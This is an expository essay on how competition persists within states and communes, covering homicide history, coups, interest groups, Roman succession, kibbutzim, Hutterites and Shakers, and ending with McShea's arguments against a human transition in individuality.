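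Researchers disagree about how many people lived in the Ukrainian settlements and whether they stayed all year. If the larger estimates are right, the settlements are evidence against a simple link between size and central control. They are easier to reconcile with scalar stress, because their houses formed neighbourhoods, some with a larger building that may have been a meeting place. The inhabitants may have settled most matters within these smaller groups, much as Johnson proposed for the !Kung.

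### Size and unity

A large population shows that people have found some way to feed a great many strangers and limit violence among them. If the population also has thousands of occupations, most people must depend on others for what they need. Neither the size of the population nor the number of occupations shows whether people want the same things. The Persian Empire was the largest polity of its time because its kings had conquered so many peoples. Estimates of its population include the people who revolted across the empire when Darius took the throne in 522 BC. His armies spent about a year suppressing the revolts.

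Hierarchy also lets a society act together without its members agreeing. A king can send an army to war after consulting six advisers, even if most of the soldiers would rather stay home for the harvest. Johnson reports that administrators usually become a smaller share of an organization as it grows, so a smaller proportion of its members make decisions for the rest.

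## Records of competition inside states

A state can make people obey even when they disagree. In the lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force", which people across its territory have to accept in practice. Everyone else may use force only where the state permits it. Weber did not expect this monopoly to end competition. If it did, people in a secure state would resemble honeybee workers that no longer try to lay eggs. In the same passage, he described politics as striving for a share of power, or for influence over how power is distributed, among states or among groups within a state.

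Historical records mostly support Weber. Killing among ordinary people became much rarer in European states, but people still compete to control the state and to gain from its decisions.

### Eight centuries of homicide

In 1278, royal justices in London reviewed 145 killings from the previous 25 years. The city had perhaps 40,000 people, so the rate was about 15 killings per 100,000 people a year. Most began as quarrels, two of them after a game of chess. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) combined about 390 local estimates of this kind with modern national statistics.

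| Period | Europe, average | England | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 32 | 23 | 56 |
| 15th century | 41 | No estimate | 73 |
| 16th century | 19 | 7 | 47 |
| 17th century | 11 | 4 to 6 | 32 |
| 18th century | 3.2 | 1 to 2 | 9 to 12 |
| 19th century | 2.6 | 1.3 to 2 | 5.5 to 18 |
| 20th century | 1.4 | 0.7 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 3.9 |

The figures are annual homicides per 100,000 people. Most of the early Italian figures come from fewer than five estimates each, and population counts are rough everywhere. Changes in record-keeping can also look like changes in violence. Homicide in German and Swiss cities seems to fall sharply in the early 1400s, probably because historians have lists of banished suspects for the earlier period and court records for the later one.

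The overall decline in homicide is too large for such problems to explain. Modern medicine would have saved many medieval victims, since in several later records only about half to two-thirds of victims died within a day of being wounded. But even if doctors could have saved half of the medieval victims, the homicide rate would still have fallen more than tenfold. Early courts missed many killings, so the true decline may have been larger.

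It is harder to say how much of the decline states caused. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that people learned self-restraint as rulers monopolized force and trade made people depend on one another. Sweden, which had a centralized court system, fits this account fairly well. Its homicide rate fell from between 30 and 60 per 100,000 in some towns around 1600 to 1.3 in the whole country by 1754. But in the early 1880s the rate was 45.1 in the district of Palermo and 3.6 in the district of Milan, although both belonged to the Italian state. Eisner notes that other scholars credit the Reformation or modern individualism, and that scholars proposed most of the explanations after the data were available.

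Homicide by elites seems to have fallen more than homicide by other people. Nobles remained rivals, but they increasingly competed at court, in lawsuits and for offices. Homicide rates exclude deaths in war and killings by governments, so they are a poor measure of violence over who controls the state.

### How dictators lose office

Dictators have more to fear from their colleagues than from crowds. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, examined dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process. The cause was clear in 303 cases:

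| How the dictator lost power | Number |
|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 |
| Popular uprising | 32 |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 |
| Assassination | 20 |
| Foreign intervention | 16 |

Svolik attributes this to the lack of any independent authority that can enforce agreements between a dictator and his allies. A dictator may promise a ministry to a general who helps him take power, but no court will make the dictator keep that promise. The general's only protection is the threat of a coup, which gives the dictator a reason to weaken him first. Regular meetings of a ruling council can ease such suspicions by letting allies see what the dictator is doing, but they do not create an independent authority to enforce agreements.

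Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded. They included only open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the chief executive, and called an attempt successful if the plotters held power for at least a week. Attempts have become less common since the 1960s. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses a broader definition and lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, including 281 conspiracies that never became attempts.

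### Civil wars

Sometimes a state's monopoly on force breaks down altogether. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Only eight were between states, and in the other 57 governments fought armed groups. The conflicts took place in 35 countries, so most countries had none (Rustad, 2026, *Conflict trends*).

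The number of conflicts is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, but the war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62 per cent of battle deaths. Another 76,500 people died in deliberate attacks on civilians, many of them in Sudan after a paramilitary force captured the city of El Fasher.

### Taxes, bribes and relatives

Competition also continues without fighting, for example through tax evasion. The IRS (2024), the US tax authority, projected that Americans paid 85 per cent of the tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time. The shortfall was $696 billion, of which the agency expected to recover about $90 billion. Some of it was late payment or honest error. The projection relies on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016.

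People's honesty depends heavily on what the authorities can see. Barry Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that Americans declare wages with 99 per cent accuracy. Employers report wages to the IRS and withhold tax from them. People misreport about 55 per cent of income for which the IRS receives little or no such information, such as some farm and rental income. People with these kinds of income may differ from wage earners in other ways, but the gap suggests that monitoring does more than loyalty to make people pay.

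Officials can abuse their positions too. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026) gives countries an average score of 42 on a scale from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean), the lowest average in more than a decade. The index records what experts and businesspeople believe, so it may partly reflect scandals in the news.

Nepotism is the form of corruption closest to the competition biologists study, because officials use a public institution to benefit their kin. VoxDev's *Bureaucratic nepotism* (2023) describes research on 1.1 million Colombian civil servants between 2011 and 2017. About 38 per cent had a relative in the public sector. After a relative became a top official, workers were 40 per cent more likely to be promoted and earned 2 to 5 per cent more. Promoted workers usually had more education and experience than those passed over, but promoted relatives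 of top officials did not.

In 2015, Colombia banned the appointment of closer relatives. The number of illegal family connections fell by almost 15 per cent, but 40 per cent of the junior and middle-ranking officials involved kept the same jobs. Top officials also began giving relatives pay rises, which the law did not restrict, instead of promotions.

Other countries seem to control such favouritism better. *Dynastic Political Rents?* (Folke, Persson and Rickne, 2017) compared the families of Swedish politicians who narrowly won or lost the chance to become mayor. A new mayor's siblings gained nothing. The mayor's children earned about 15 per cent more, but they were also more likely to put off higher education, which would let them start earning sooner. Their higher earnings therefore probably didn't come from jobs given to them improperly.

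### Olson on small groups

A group can also use the law to benefit at everyone else's expense. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups are often better at this than large ones.

Suppose a limit on sugar imports raises prices. It costs 100 million households $10 each, or $1 billion in total, and gives 4,000 growers $200,000 each, or $800 million. The country loses $200 million overall. Now suppose that a lobbying campaign costing $5 million would decide whether the limit stays. A person or firm will pay for the whole campaign if

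share of the group's gain × total gain > cost of the campaign

A company that receives 5 per cent of the growers' gain has $40 million at stake, so it would pay for the campaign even if no other grower helped. A household would save only $10 if the limit were defeated, and it would save that even if other people did the work, so it has little reason even to learn about the policy.

Large groups can overcome this problem by offering members benefits that nonmembers don't get. AARP, an American organization for older people, lobbies for its tens of millions of members and also offers them discounts and access to insurance. Governments can also make membership compulsory, as some have done with trade unions and professional bodies.

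In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson argued that special-interest groups accumulate in stable countries and slow economic growth by protecting old firms and jobs. War and occupation had broken up many of these groups in Germany and Japan, which then grew faster than Britain. But Germany and Japan were also rebuilding and could copy technology from richer countries. The economist Jac Heckelman reviewed tests of the theory in 2007 and found mixed results, with more tests supporting it than not.

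Size can sometimes help a group act collectively. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell pointed out in 1988 that some benefits take the same resources to provide however many people enjoy them. A larger group is more likely to contain a few people who care enough to contribute those resources. This may help explain how campaigners won clean-air laws that well-organized industries opposed.

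Customs officers enforce import limits, so no private violence is needed. A stronger state therefore does not remove this kind of conflict and can make the winners' gains more secure.

### Turchin on surplus elites

Peter Turchin's theory concerns people who want power and cannot get it. When workers are plentiful, wages fall behind the growth of the economy and employers become richer. More families can then afford to prepare their children for high positions, but the number of ministers, judges and generals grows slowly, so more aspirants fail. If there are 1,000 posts, a two-thirds increase in aspirants, from 1,200 to 2,000, raises the number who fail fivefold, from 200 to 1,000. Some of those who fail turn against the government and recruit followers among badly paid workers.

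Turchin developed these ideas from the sociologist Jack Goldstone's research on early modern revolutions. They can be written as a formula:

political stress = potential to mobilize the masses × potential to mobilize elites × the state's financial distress

The first factor rises when wages lag and many young people live in cities. The second rises when elites outnumber the available posts and their incomes fall. The third rises with public debt and distrust of the government. Because the factors are multiplied together, a surplus of elites is much less dangerous when workers are prospering and the government's finances are sound.

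In 2010, Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. Turchin and Andrey Korotayev reported in 2020 that riots and anti-government demonstrations had increased in the United States and several European countries. But the financial crisis that began before the forecast, or the spread of social media during the decade, could also have caused the increase, so we can't tell from one successful forecast which causes were responsible.

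China provides a better test of the part about elites. For centuries, young men had studied for examinations that led to government posts, until the court suddenly abolished them in 1905. Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia found in 2016 that areas with more examination places per person produced more revolutionaries after that, and had more uprisings in 1911, when the revolution that ended imperial rule began. This supports the claim that blocked ambition can cause revolt, although the cause here was a loss of opportunities rather than a growing number of aspirants.

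Turchin's larger claim, that societies pass through long cycles of stability and crisis, is less certain. The United States is too young to have had many such cycles, and researchers have to choose indirect measures of elite competition, such as the number of lawyers. Daniel Hoyer, Turchin and colleagues compared 168 past crises and found no typical course or outcome. Surplus elites seem to make conflict more likely without determining how it unfolds.

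### Who guards the guards?

A stronger police force or army can stop most people from fighting each other, but its commanders can use it to seize power. Control of the force is the most valuable prize in the country because whoever has it can collect taxes, appoint officials and punish rivals.

Suppose a plotter gains *R* by taking power and loses *L* if the plot fails. Attempting a coup is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than

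*L* / (*R* + *L*)

If power is worth nine times what a plotter would lose by failing (*L*), a plot is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If the state grows richer and power is worth 99 times *L*, a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough. A bigger army makes success less likely for a farmer with a rifle, but not for the general who commands it. Harsher penalties increase *L*, but the ruler needs loyal soldiers to carry them out.

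Competition inside a state can continue after a coup, as it did in Niger. In 2023, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who commanded the presidential guard, overthrew the president. In August 2026, soldiers mutinied against Tchiani's government, apparently because of worsening jihadist attacks. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) reports that the mutineers held out at an air base until Russian troops helped loyal forces defeat them. The government now relies partly on 200 to 300 foreign soldiers for protection from its own army.

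Rulers often create rival forces to watch one another. Erica De Bruin found in 2018 that this makes coup attempts more likely to fail but does not deter them. The risk of an attempt also rises in the year after a ruler creates a new rival force, perhaps because officers fear losing influence.

### Rome from 193 to 293

The Roman Empire had courts, tax collectors and several hundred thousand professional soldiers, but no settled rule for choosing an emperor. In March 193, the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's bodyguard, murdered Pertinax, who had ruled for less than three months and had tried to discipline them. The guards then auctioned the throne. According to the historian Cassius Dio, the senator Didius Julianus won by promising each man 25,000 sesterces, several years' pay.

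Armies in the provinces proclaimed their own commanders emperor. One of these commanders, Septimius Severus, marched on Rome, and Julianus died after nine weeks in power. Severus dismissed the entire guard and replaced it with his own soldiers. It took him until 197 to defeat his rivals. He then tried to protect his family by raising the army's pay and stationing a new legion near Rome.

Severus's precautions did not work for long. He died in 211, and within a year his son Caracalla had his own brother and co-emperor killed. In 217 the commander of the guard, Macrinus, had Caracalla murdered and took his place. Macrinus lost power to a rival a year later. The guards killed that rival in 222, and soldiers killed the next emperor in 235. In 238, men from the legion that Severus had stationed near Rome murdered the emperor Maximinus.

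More than 20 Roman emperors ruled between 235 and 284. Most died violently, many of them killed by their own troops. For part of this time, Gaul and much of the east had separate rulers. Aurelian reunited the empire by 274, and his officers murdered him the following year.

Most of the empire's inhabitants took no part in these struggles, but ordinary people still had to pay for the army. Caracalla had made nearly all free people Roman citizens in 212, but shared citizenship did not settle who should command the army. Emperors put less silver in their coins to cover military pay and other costs, and by about 270 the main silver coin was less than 5 per cent silver.

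Diocletian, who took power in 284, tried sharing it. By 293 the empire had two senior emperors and two junior ones, so that an emperor was close to each threatened frontier and each senior emperor had a successor. The arrangement lasted until Diocletian retired in 305. A year later, soldiers in York proclaimed Constantine emperor, and the civil wars that followed did not end until 324.

Better rules could have prevented some of this. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and found that rivals deposed fewer of them where the eldest son inherited the throne. A known heir gives courtiers someone to support after the king dies, and a young heir has time to wait. The rule gave people who wanted the throne less to gain by fighting for it.

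### Rivalry under rules

In July 1945, less than three months after victory in Europe, Winston Churchill lost an election. He resigned on the day of the result, although his government commanded millions of soldiers. A British prime minister who left office kept his life, his property and a chance of returning to power, as Churchill did in 1951. He had far less to lose than a Roman emperor, so he had much less reason to resist. Rules that protect losers in this way may be one reason why Europe had only 12 of the 457 coup attempts that Powell and Thyne counted, even though its richer states are more valuable prizes.

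Many political thinkers and economists think this kind of rivalry benefits the whole society. Governments that can lose elections have a reason to listen to voters. A baker who charges too much loses customers to competitors. In court, each side looks for evidence that the other would prefer to hide. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 per cent in the long run. Transparency International finds that democracies usually control corruption better than autocracies, though many democracies have recently become worse at it.

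On this reading, competition inside states is not a sign of an unfinished transition, because a human body also uses competition among its parts and is still considered fully an individual. During an infection, for example, immune cells called B cells compete to bind to the invader, and those that bind best multiply.

The comparison with B cells is limited because a winning B cell leaves no descendants outside the body, whereas a company that wins customers keeps the profits and can spend them on lobbying for rules that keep competitors out. A party that wins an election can redraw electoral districts in its favour. Competition benefits the whole society only while competitors cannot rewrite the rules for themselves, and Olson's growers and the Colombian officials show how hard it is to stop them.

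Elections and markets, like paid work, need people to have separate interests. A candidate who did not care about winning would have no reason to court voters. A society that relies on such rivalry could therefore work well and remain stable without moving closer to being a single individual.

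## Communes that tried to merge individual and group interests

Some communities have tried to remove the separate interests that markets and elections rely on. Their members gave up private property, and in a few communities they also gave up the family household or the right to decide whether to have children. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) treats such communes as natural experiments in how far a group's authority can control individual desires.

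These experiments have no proper control group. People choose to join communes, so they are probably more willing to share than their neighbours before they join. Communes also exist inside larger states, which defend them, enforce their contracts and provide markets for their goods. Members who dislike the rules can usually leave, whereas a whole country has to accommodate its dissenters. A commune can also last for decades while making its members miserable, so survival is only a rough measure of success.

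Four cases differ in how much of private life they replaced:

| | Kibbutzim, until the 1980s | Hutterites | Oneida, 1848–1880 | Shakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Marriage | Couples | Couples | All men with all women | None |
| Who decided on births | Couples | Couples | A committee, from 1869 | Members had no children |
| Where children lived | Mostly in children's houses | With their parents | In a children's house | With appointed caretakers |

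### Religious and secular communes in America

In nineteenth-century America, religious communes lasted much longer than secular ones. In a 2000 study of 200 communes, the anthropologist Richard Sosis found that 39 per cent of the religious ones still existed twenty years after they began, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones. Bader and colleagues cite a 1973 study of 143 communes, in which 63 per cent of the religious ones and 17 per cent of the secular ones survived for ten years. The two samples probably overlap a good deal.

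One explanation is that secular communes promised a better life on earth, and members could see whether they were getting it. Religious communes promised rewards after death, so a bad harvest did not disprove the promise. Religious leaders could also appeal to doctrine when members disagreed.

Most early research did not control for other differences between religious and secular communes. Bader and colleagues did so with 454 American communes listed in a 1995 directory. By 2000, 86 per cent of the religious communes and 78 per cent of the secular ones had survived. But religion had no significant effect on survival once the researchers controlled for size, age, land ownership and several other features. Communes that were larger, older or owned their land were more likely to survive.

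This result does not overturn the nineteenth-century one. Only 233 communes had complete data, and the estimated odds of survival were still about 50 per cent higher for religious communes, though this difference could have been due to chance. The communes averaged 18 members, and only a quarter required members to share their income, so many were very different from Shaker villages. The directory left out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which include some of the longest-lasting religious communities. If religion helps communes reach old age, comparing communes of the same age hides part of its effect.

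### Costly requirements

Religious communes may have outlasted secular ones because they demanded more of their members. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, used historical records of 83 nineteenth-century communes to count the constraints and rituals that each imposed, such as giving up alcohol or meat, following a dress code and cutting ties with outsiders. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many as secular ones. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but the number made no clear difference among secular communes.

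The theory behind this research is that demanding requirements deter free riders. Suppose life in a commune is worth $80 a week to a believer and $40 to someone who only wants free meals. If the rules and prayers are a burden equivalent to $60 a week for each of them, only the believer gains by joining. *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, also by Sosis, builds on the anthropologist William Irons's idea that religious rituals are "hard-to-fake" signs of commitment.

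The theory does not explain why requirements failed to help secular communes, since a ban on tobacco should deter free riders whether or not the ban is religious. Perhaps people resent a sacrifice less if they consider it sacred. Hardship might also strengthen members' identity fusion with the group instead of keeping anyone out. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a commune with devoted members can ask more of them, and one that lasts has more time to add rules.

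Experiments provide some separate support. Sosis and the economist Bradley Ruffle asked pairs of people from the same kibbutz to decide how much money to take from a shared pot. On religious kibbutzim, men who attended communal prayers more often took less. This is still a correlation, so it may simply be that more cooperative men go to prayers more often.

### Equal pay on the kibbutz

Jewish immigrants founded the first kibbutz, Degania, near the Sea of Galilee in 1910. By 1990 about 125,000 people lived on kibbutzim. Members of a traditional kibbutz owned almost nothing privately, ate together and received the same income whatever job they did. Equal sharing was partly an ideal and partly insurance, because malaria could keep half the workers in bed on a bad day and the young founders did not yet know which of them would be the most productive.

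Equal pay gives people little financial reason to work hard. On a kibbutz with 440 members, someone whose extra work earns the kibbutz 100 shekels gets back less than a quarter of a shekel. Yet in every census from 1961 to 1995, kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Israeli Jews. Members lived and worked beside one another, so everyone noticed who was missing from the fields. A veteran of Degania recalled that nobody said a word to one shirker, but the atmosphere around him at dinner made him leave the next morning.

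Neighbours can check the hours someone works more easily than the quality of the work. In a 2005 survey, members of kibbutzim with more equal pay rated their community's work ethic lower, but they also reported a better social atmosphere, so equal pay seems to have had a benefit too.

Kibbutzim found it harder to keep skilled members than to get people to turn up for work. The economist Ran Abramitzky linked Israeli census records from 1983 and 1995 and found that 343 of 1,577 adult kibbutz members, or 22 per cent, had left in between. *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* reports that those who left were more educated than those who stayed. Educated people also tend to leave other rural areas, but the education gap between leavers and stayers was larger on kibbutzim. Newcomers had earned about 20 per cent less than other Israelis before they joined, even though kibbutzim screened applicants.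 *Review of: The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, on Abramitzky's later book, advises caution in generalizing from these 12 years, which included a severe financial crisis.

Departures of this kind can lead to more departures. Suppose half the members produce 150 units each and the other half 50, so everyone receives an equal share of 100. If half of the high producers leave, the share falls to about 83, which gives the remaining high producers more reason to leave.

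Kibbutzim discouraged members from leaving by making it expensive. As Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine, "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house." For many years, kibbutzim also discouraged members from studying subjects that would have been useful elsewhere, such as law.

These measures became less effective in the late 1980s. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily while inflation made loans cheap, and could not repay when the government raised interest rates. In the 1990s, Israel's technology boom raised the wages that skilled members could earn in the cities. *The Limits of Equality*, another of Abramitzky's papers, found that wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and kept more of their equality. Belief also mattered, as kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep equal pay.

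Most kibbutzim then let pay depend on work. The Jerusalem Post's *Only 25 percent of kibbutzim still adhere to collective model* reports that four had done so by 1996, while another six paid small salaries on top of equal shares. By about 2010, according to Friedman, 188 kibbutzim, or 72 per cent, had differential pay, though their members still owned factories and buildings jointly. Getz and Goldemberg's Hebrew-language survey, *Communal and Interwoven Kibbutzim* (2025), counted 34 communal kibbutzim at the end of 2024, or 13 per cent, down from 41 five years earlier.

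Even these 34 are less communal than they used to be. Twenty charge members for electricity, and 23 allow private cars. Four admit new members on the terms of a reformed kibbutz, while older members still share equally. Religious kibbutzim have changed least, with 31 per cent still communal compared with 12 per cent in the two main secular movements. This fits Sosis's results, but 31 per cent is only five kibbutzim.

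Kibbutzim have fared better as places to live than their practice of equal pay has. Davar, an Israeli news site, puts their total population at more than 190,000, including residents who are not members.

### The children's houses

On most traditional kibbutzim, children slept in separate houses with others their age and saw their parents for a few hours a day. The founders wanted to free women from housework and teach children to put the group first.

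Parents increasingly objected to communal sleeping, and by the late 1990s the last kibbutzim had given it up. Research supported some of their worries. In 1994, Abraham Sagi and colleagues compared 48 kibbutz infants, all of whom spent the day in communal care. Of those who slept at home, 80 per cent were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 48 per cent of those who slept in a children's house. The sample was small, and adults who grew up in the houses have given very mixed accounts of them.

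Bringing the children home also put pressure on equal pay, because some of the borrowing of the 1980s paid for larger family homes.

The children's houses never removed competition over reproduction. Couples still decided how many children to have, but the whole kibbutz paid to raise them. Between 1961 and 1995, kibbutz women aged 30 to 44 had more children on average than women in Israeli cities. Rural families are often larger anyway, but the difference is also what one would expect if parents pay only a small share of the cost.

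### Oneida's control of marriage and births

The Oneida Community in New York went further than the kibbutzim. Its founder, the preacher John Humphrey Noyes, taught that selfless people should not keep a husband or wife to themselves. From 1848, members considered every man married to every woman. If a couple grew too attached, other members criticized them and could separate them. Men practised a form of birth control that kept births rare for the first 20 years.

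In 1869, Noyes began a breeding programme at Oneida in which couples who wanted a child needed approval, which for much of the programme came from a committee. The programme produced 58 children in ten years in a community of about 300 people, and Noyes fathered at least nine of them. Whoever decides which members may breed can favour themselves, and Oneida had nothing like the honeybees' mutual policing to prevent this.

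Parents stayed attached to their own children despite the rules. The children moved to a communal house once they could walk, and the staff cut visits if a mother and child seemed too close. Noyes's son Pierrepont later wrote that his mother had begged him not to cry when a visit ended, for fear of losing the next one.

Group marriage at Oneida lasted only as long as Noyes's authority. He wanted his son Theodore to succeed him, but Theodore had lost his faith, and a rival faction wanted a say in running the community. Many younger members wanted ordinary marriages. In June 1879 Noyes fled to Canada, fearing arrest over his sexual relations with young girls. The community gave up group marriage two months later, and many couples soon married. On 1 January 1881 a joint-stock company took over the community's property, and the former members became shareholders.

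### Shaker celibacy

The Shakers removed reproductive competition. *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes* (Coşgel, 2022) describes them as a religious society committed to celibacy and joint ownership of property. Their leader, Ann Lee, brought a few followers from England to America in 1774. Married converts lived as brother and sister, and caretakers raised any children the couples had brought with them.

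Shaker communities show that a commune can be efficient. *Productivity of a commune* (1998) used census records from 1850 to 1880 to compare Shaker farms and workshops with others nearby, and found that the Shaker ones were generally just as productive. The Shakers also didn't depend on one leader. After Ann Lee, who led them, died in 1784, her successors set up a ministry that continued to choose new leaders.

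The Shakers were celibate, so they depended on outsiders for new members. A community of 4,000 whose members stay for an average of 20 years needs 200 recruits a year to keep its numbers steady. The Shakers took in many orphans and children of poor families, but most left when they grew up. After the Civil War, factories and cities offered young people other ways to make a living. Membership fell from about 4,000 in the mid-1800s to fewer than 1,000 by 1900, and only a handful of Shakers remain, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine.

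Like the court eunuchs, the Shakers had no equivalent of an insect colony's queen to produce their successors. Catholic monasteries also require celibacy but have lasted much longer, partly because they can recruit from a large population of Catholic families.

### Why most communes failed

Communes often failed early if they let in anyone who came. In 1825 the manufacturer Robert Owen invited people to join a community at New Harmony, Indiana, and about 800 arrived within weeks. Too few of them had useful skills or wanted to farm, and members argued over who was doing enough. The community broke up in 1827.

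Communes with a stronger start often struggled when the founders' children, who had not chosen communal life, grew up. The Amana colonies in Iowa, which German religious immigrants set up in the 1850s, shared their property for more than 70 years. By the 1920s, many younger members wanted wages and cars, and some people avoided work while others supported them. In 1932, with the colonies short of money, members voted to turn their businesses into a company and pay wages, but they kept their church.

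It is hard to tell which cause mattered most in any one commune, because when belief weakens, people work less and leave more readily, and each departure makes the commune poorer for those who stay. John Murray, an economic historian who studied Shaker manuscripts, found that both religious belief and economic incentives affected who joined and who left.

### How Hutterite colonies divide

About 50,000 Hutterites live in more than 500 farming colonies, mostly in western Canada and the northern United States. They belong to a Christian movement that began sharing property in Moravia in 1528. In Russia they gave up sharing property for about 40 years before resuming in 1859. When some 1,200 Hutterites moved to America in the 1870s, only about a third chose to settle in colonies, and the rest took private farms. Today's Hutterites mostly descend from the colony settlers.

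A colony prepares to split before it grows past about 150 people, which limits scalar stress. It saves for years to buy land and build a daughter colony. Traditionally, members then divide the families into two groups with a similar mix of ages and skills. Everyone packs, and a draw decides which group will leave. Nobody knows in advance who will move, so everyone has a reason to build the new colony well and keep the groups equal. In 1994, David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober compared this to the process that gives each gene a fair chance of entering an egg or sperm.

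Splitting a colony also doubles the number of positions for preachers and farm managers. Ambitious young men can therefore gain positions without driving out older men, which eases the competition that Turchin blames for political crises.

Unlike Oneida and the Shakers, the Hutterites kept the family. Married couples have their own apartments and raise their own children, who start communal kindergarten at about three. Large families have supplied nearly all new members. If each couple raises six children and a quarter of them leave, the next generation is still more than twice as large as the last. Birth rates have fallen far since the 1950s, when married women had about ten children on average, so colonies now depend more on persuading young people to stay.

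Much of Hutterite life encourages members to stay in the colony. Children grow up speaking a German dialect, wear distinctive clothes and often leave school at about 15. They become full members only through adult baptism, which they need to marry in the church. Anyone who leaves gets no share of the property. In 1970, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld this rule in *Hofer v. Hofer*, a case brought by men whose colony had expelled them for joining another church. The colonies thus rely on the state to enforce one of their most important rules.

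Hutterite colonies still have serious disputes. In 1992, one of the three main Hutterite branches split over its leader, which set relatives and neighbouring colonies against each other. Good rules only partly explain the Hutterites' success, because they are also unusually closely related for such a large population. Most of their ancestry goes back to fewer than 90 people.

### Families and the freedom to leave

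Hutterite colonies come closer than most human groups to reproducing as units. A parent colony splits to form a daughter colony, much as honeybee colonies do when they swarm, and passes on people, customs and equipment. But each Hutterite couple has its own children, and women usually move to their husbands' colonies when they marry. This keeps colonies genetically alike and gives people close relatives in several of them.

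The Hutterites show that people can share nearly all their property for generations while keeping their families and the freedom to leave. They have done so in small groups with a strong common faith and few ties to outsiders, conditions most people would not accept. None of these four communes replaced the family for long while producing its own next generation.

The freedom to leave both helps and harms a commune. People who would otherwise fight the rules can go, so the remaining members agree more, but the most skilled can also take their abilities elsewhere. A state that tries to share wealth far more equally than its neighbours faces the same problem. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and well trained, and the government then built the Berlin Wall to stop others from leaving. The wall kept people in for 28 years, but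 many still wanted to leave, and tens of thousands did so within weeks of Hungary opening its border with Austria in September 1989.

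## Arguments that no transition in individuality is under way

Some biologists and philosophers doubt that human societies are moving towards individuality at all. In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, McShea (2023) compares these societies with bodies and colonies that did become individuals, and concludes that humans do not seem to be undergoing the same transition.

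McShea gives reasons to doubt that human societies have become individuals but takes no firm position on the question. The paper leaves aside the possibility that a transition has begun but is incomplete. It applies the same tests to genetic and cultural evolution, so supporters of the transition claim cannot answer it just by pointing out that human societies evolve through culture.

### Overlapping memberships

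Selection can turn a group into an individual only if the group is already a distinct thing. McShea suggests that the members of a distinct group interact much more with one another than with outsiders. The parts of organisms easily meet this standard because organelles sit inside cells and cells inside organs. A clique at a party meets it for a while, but stops doing so as its members start talking to other guests.

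People belong to many overlapping groups at once, whereas a liver cell deals only with other parts of the same body. Families extend across villages, and trade associations across countries. If a teacher regularly deals with 12 relatives, 20 colleagues, 15 members of her church and 13 neighbours, and nobody is in two of these groups, then no group accounts for more than a third of her contacts.

States do have parts nested inside larger parts. Turchin, in *Multilevel Selection II*, uses France as an example. The Romans divided Gaul into about 300 districts that matched tribal territories, and grouped these into about 60 larger units that matched tribal confederations. Eighteenth-century France still had 40 provinces that roughly corresponded to the larger units, and Auvergne is still named after a confederation, the Arverni. But only the territories were nested so neatly, since a merchant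 in Auvergne could have suppliers in another province and belong to a church that covered much of Europe.

McShea has no data on how people's contacts are distributed and calls these judgements impressionistic. Counting these contacts might show that countries are fairly distinct, since most people's relatives, friends and colleagues live in the same country as they do. The objection is stronger against firms, clubs and churches.

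### Societies that grow but seldom reproduce

McShea distinguishes three ways in which one thing can do better than another under natural selection:

- Persistence: it lasts longer, like a single-celled organism that can survive for long periods in a protective shell.
- Growth: it gets bigger, like an aspen that spreads across a hillside by sending up new stems.
- Reproduction: it leaves more offspring.

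Only reproduction is good at producing complex adaptations, because it tests many variations at once. Suppose one new variation in 1,000 is useful. If 10,000 beetles are each born with one new variation, about ten useful ones appear in one generation. If ten empires each try one random change a year, together they find about one useful change per century.

Human societies mostly persist and grow. Some split or found colonies, but McShea thinks most have probably left no daughter societies. If so, selection among them would be too slow and weak to produce anything as integrated as an ant colony. Hutterite colonies do split regularly, but their members still have separate families, so regular group reproduction does not quickly remove the members' separate interests.

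### Specialists who can change jobs

Biologists treat division of labour as a sign of how far a group has become an individual. A mammal has hundreds of types of cell and a sponge only about six. Cells usually specialize permanently, and a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. People specialize mostly in what they do, and a firefighter can become a pianist. Basketball teams recruit people who are already tall, whereas a leafcutter colony raises its soldiers to be large. McShea allows that flexible specialization may work better than permanent specialization, but the flexible kind does not match what happened in earlier transitions.

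Specialization in breeding seems to come before other kinds of specialization. McShea cites a model by the palaeontologist Carl Simpson that explains why. If 1 per cent of a colony's members are defective, a new colony started by 100 random members has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one defective founder, compared with 1 per cent for a colony started by a single specialized breeder. Once a few members do all the breeding, the others can specialize in further tasks. Simpson found this pattern across thousands of social and colonial species. Corals have no specialized breeders and almost no division of labour, while bryozoans, tiny animals that also live in colonies, have specialized breeders as well as members that only feed or defend.

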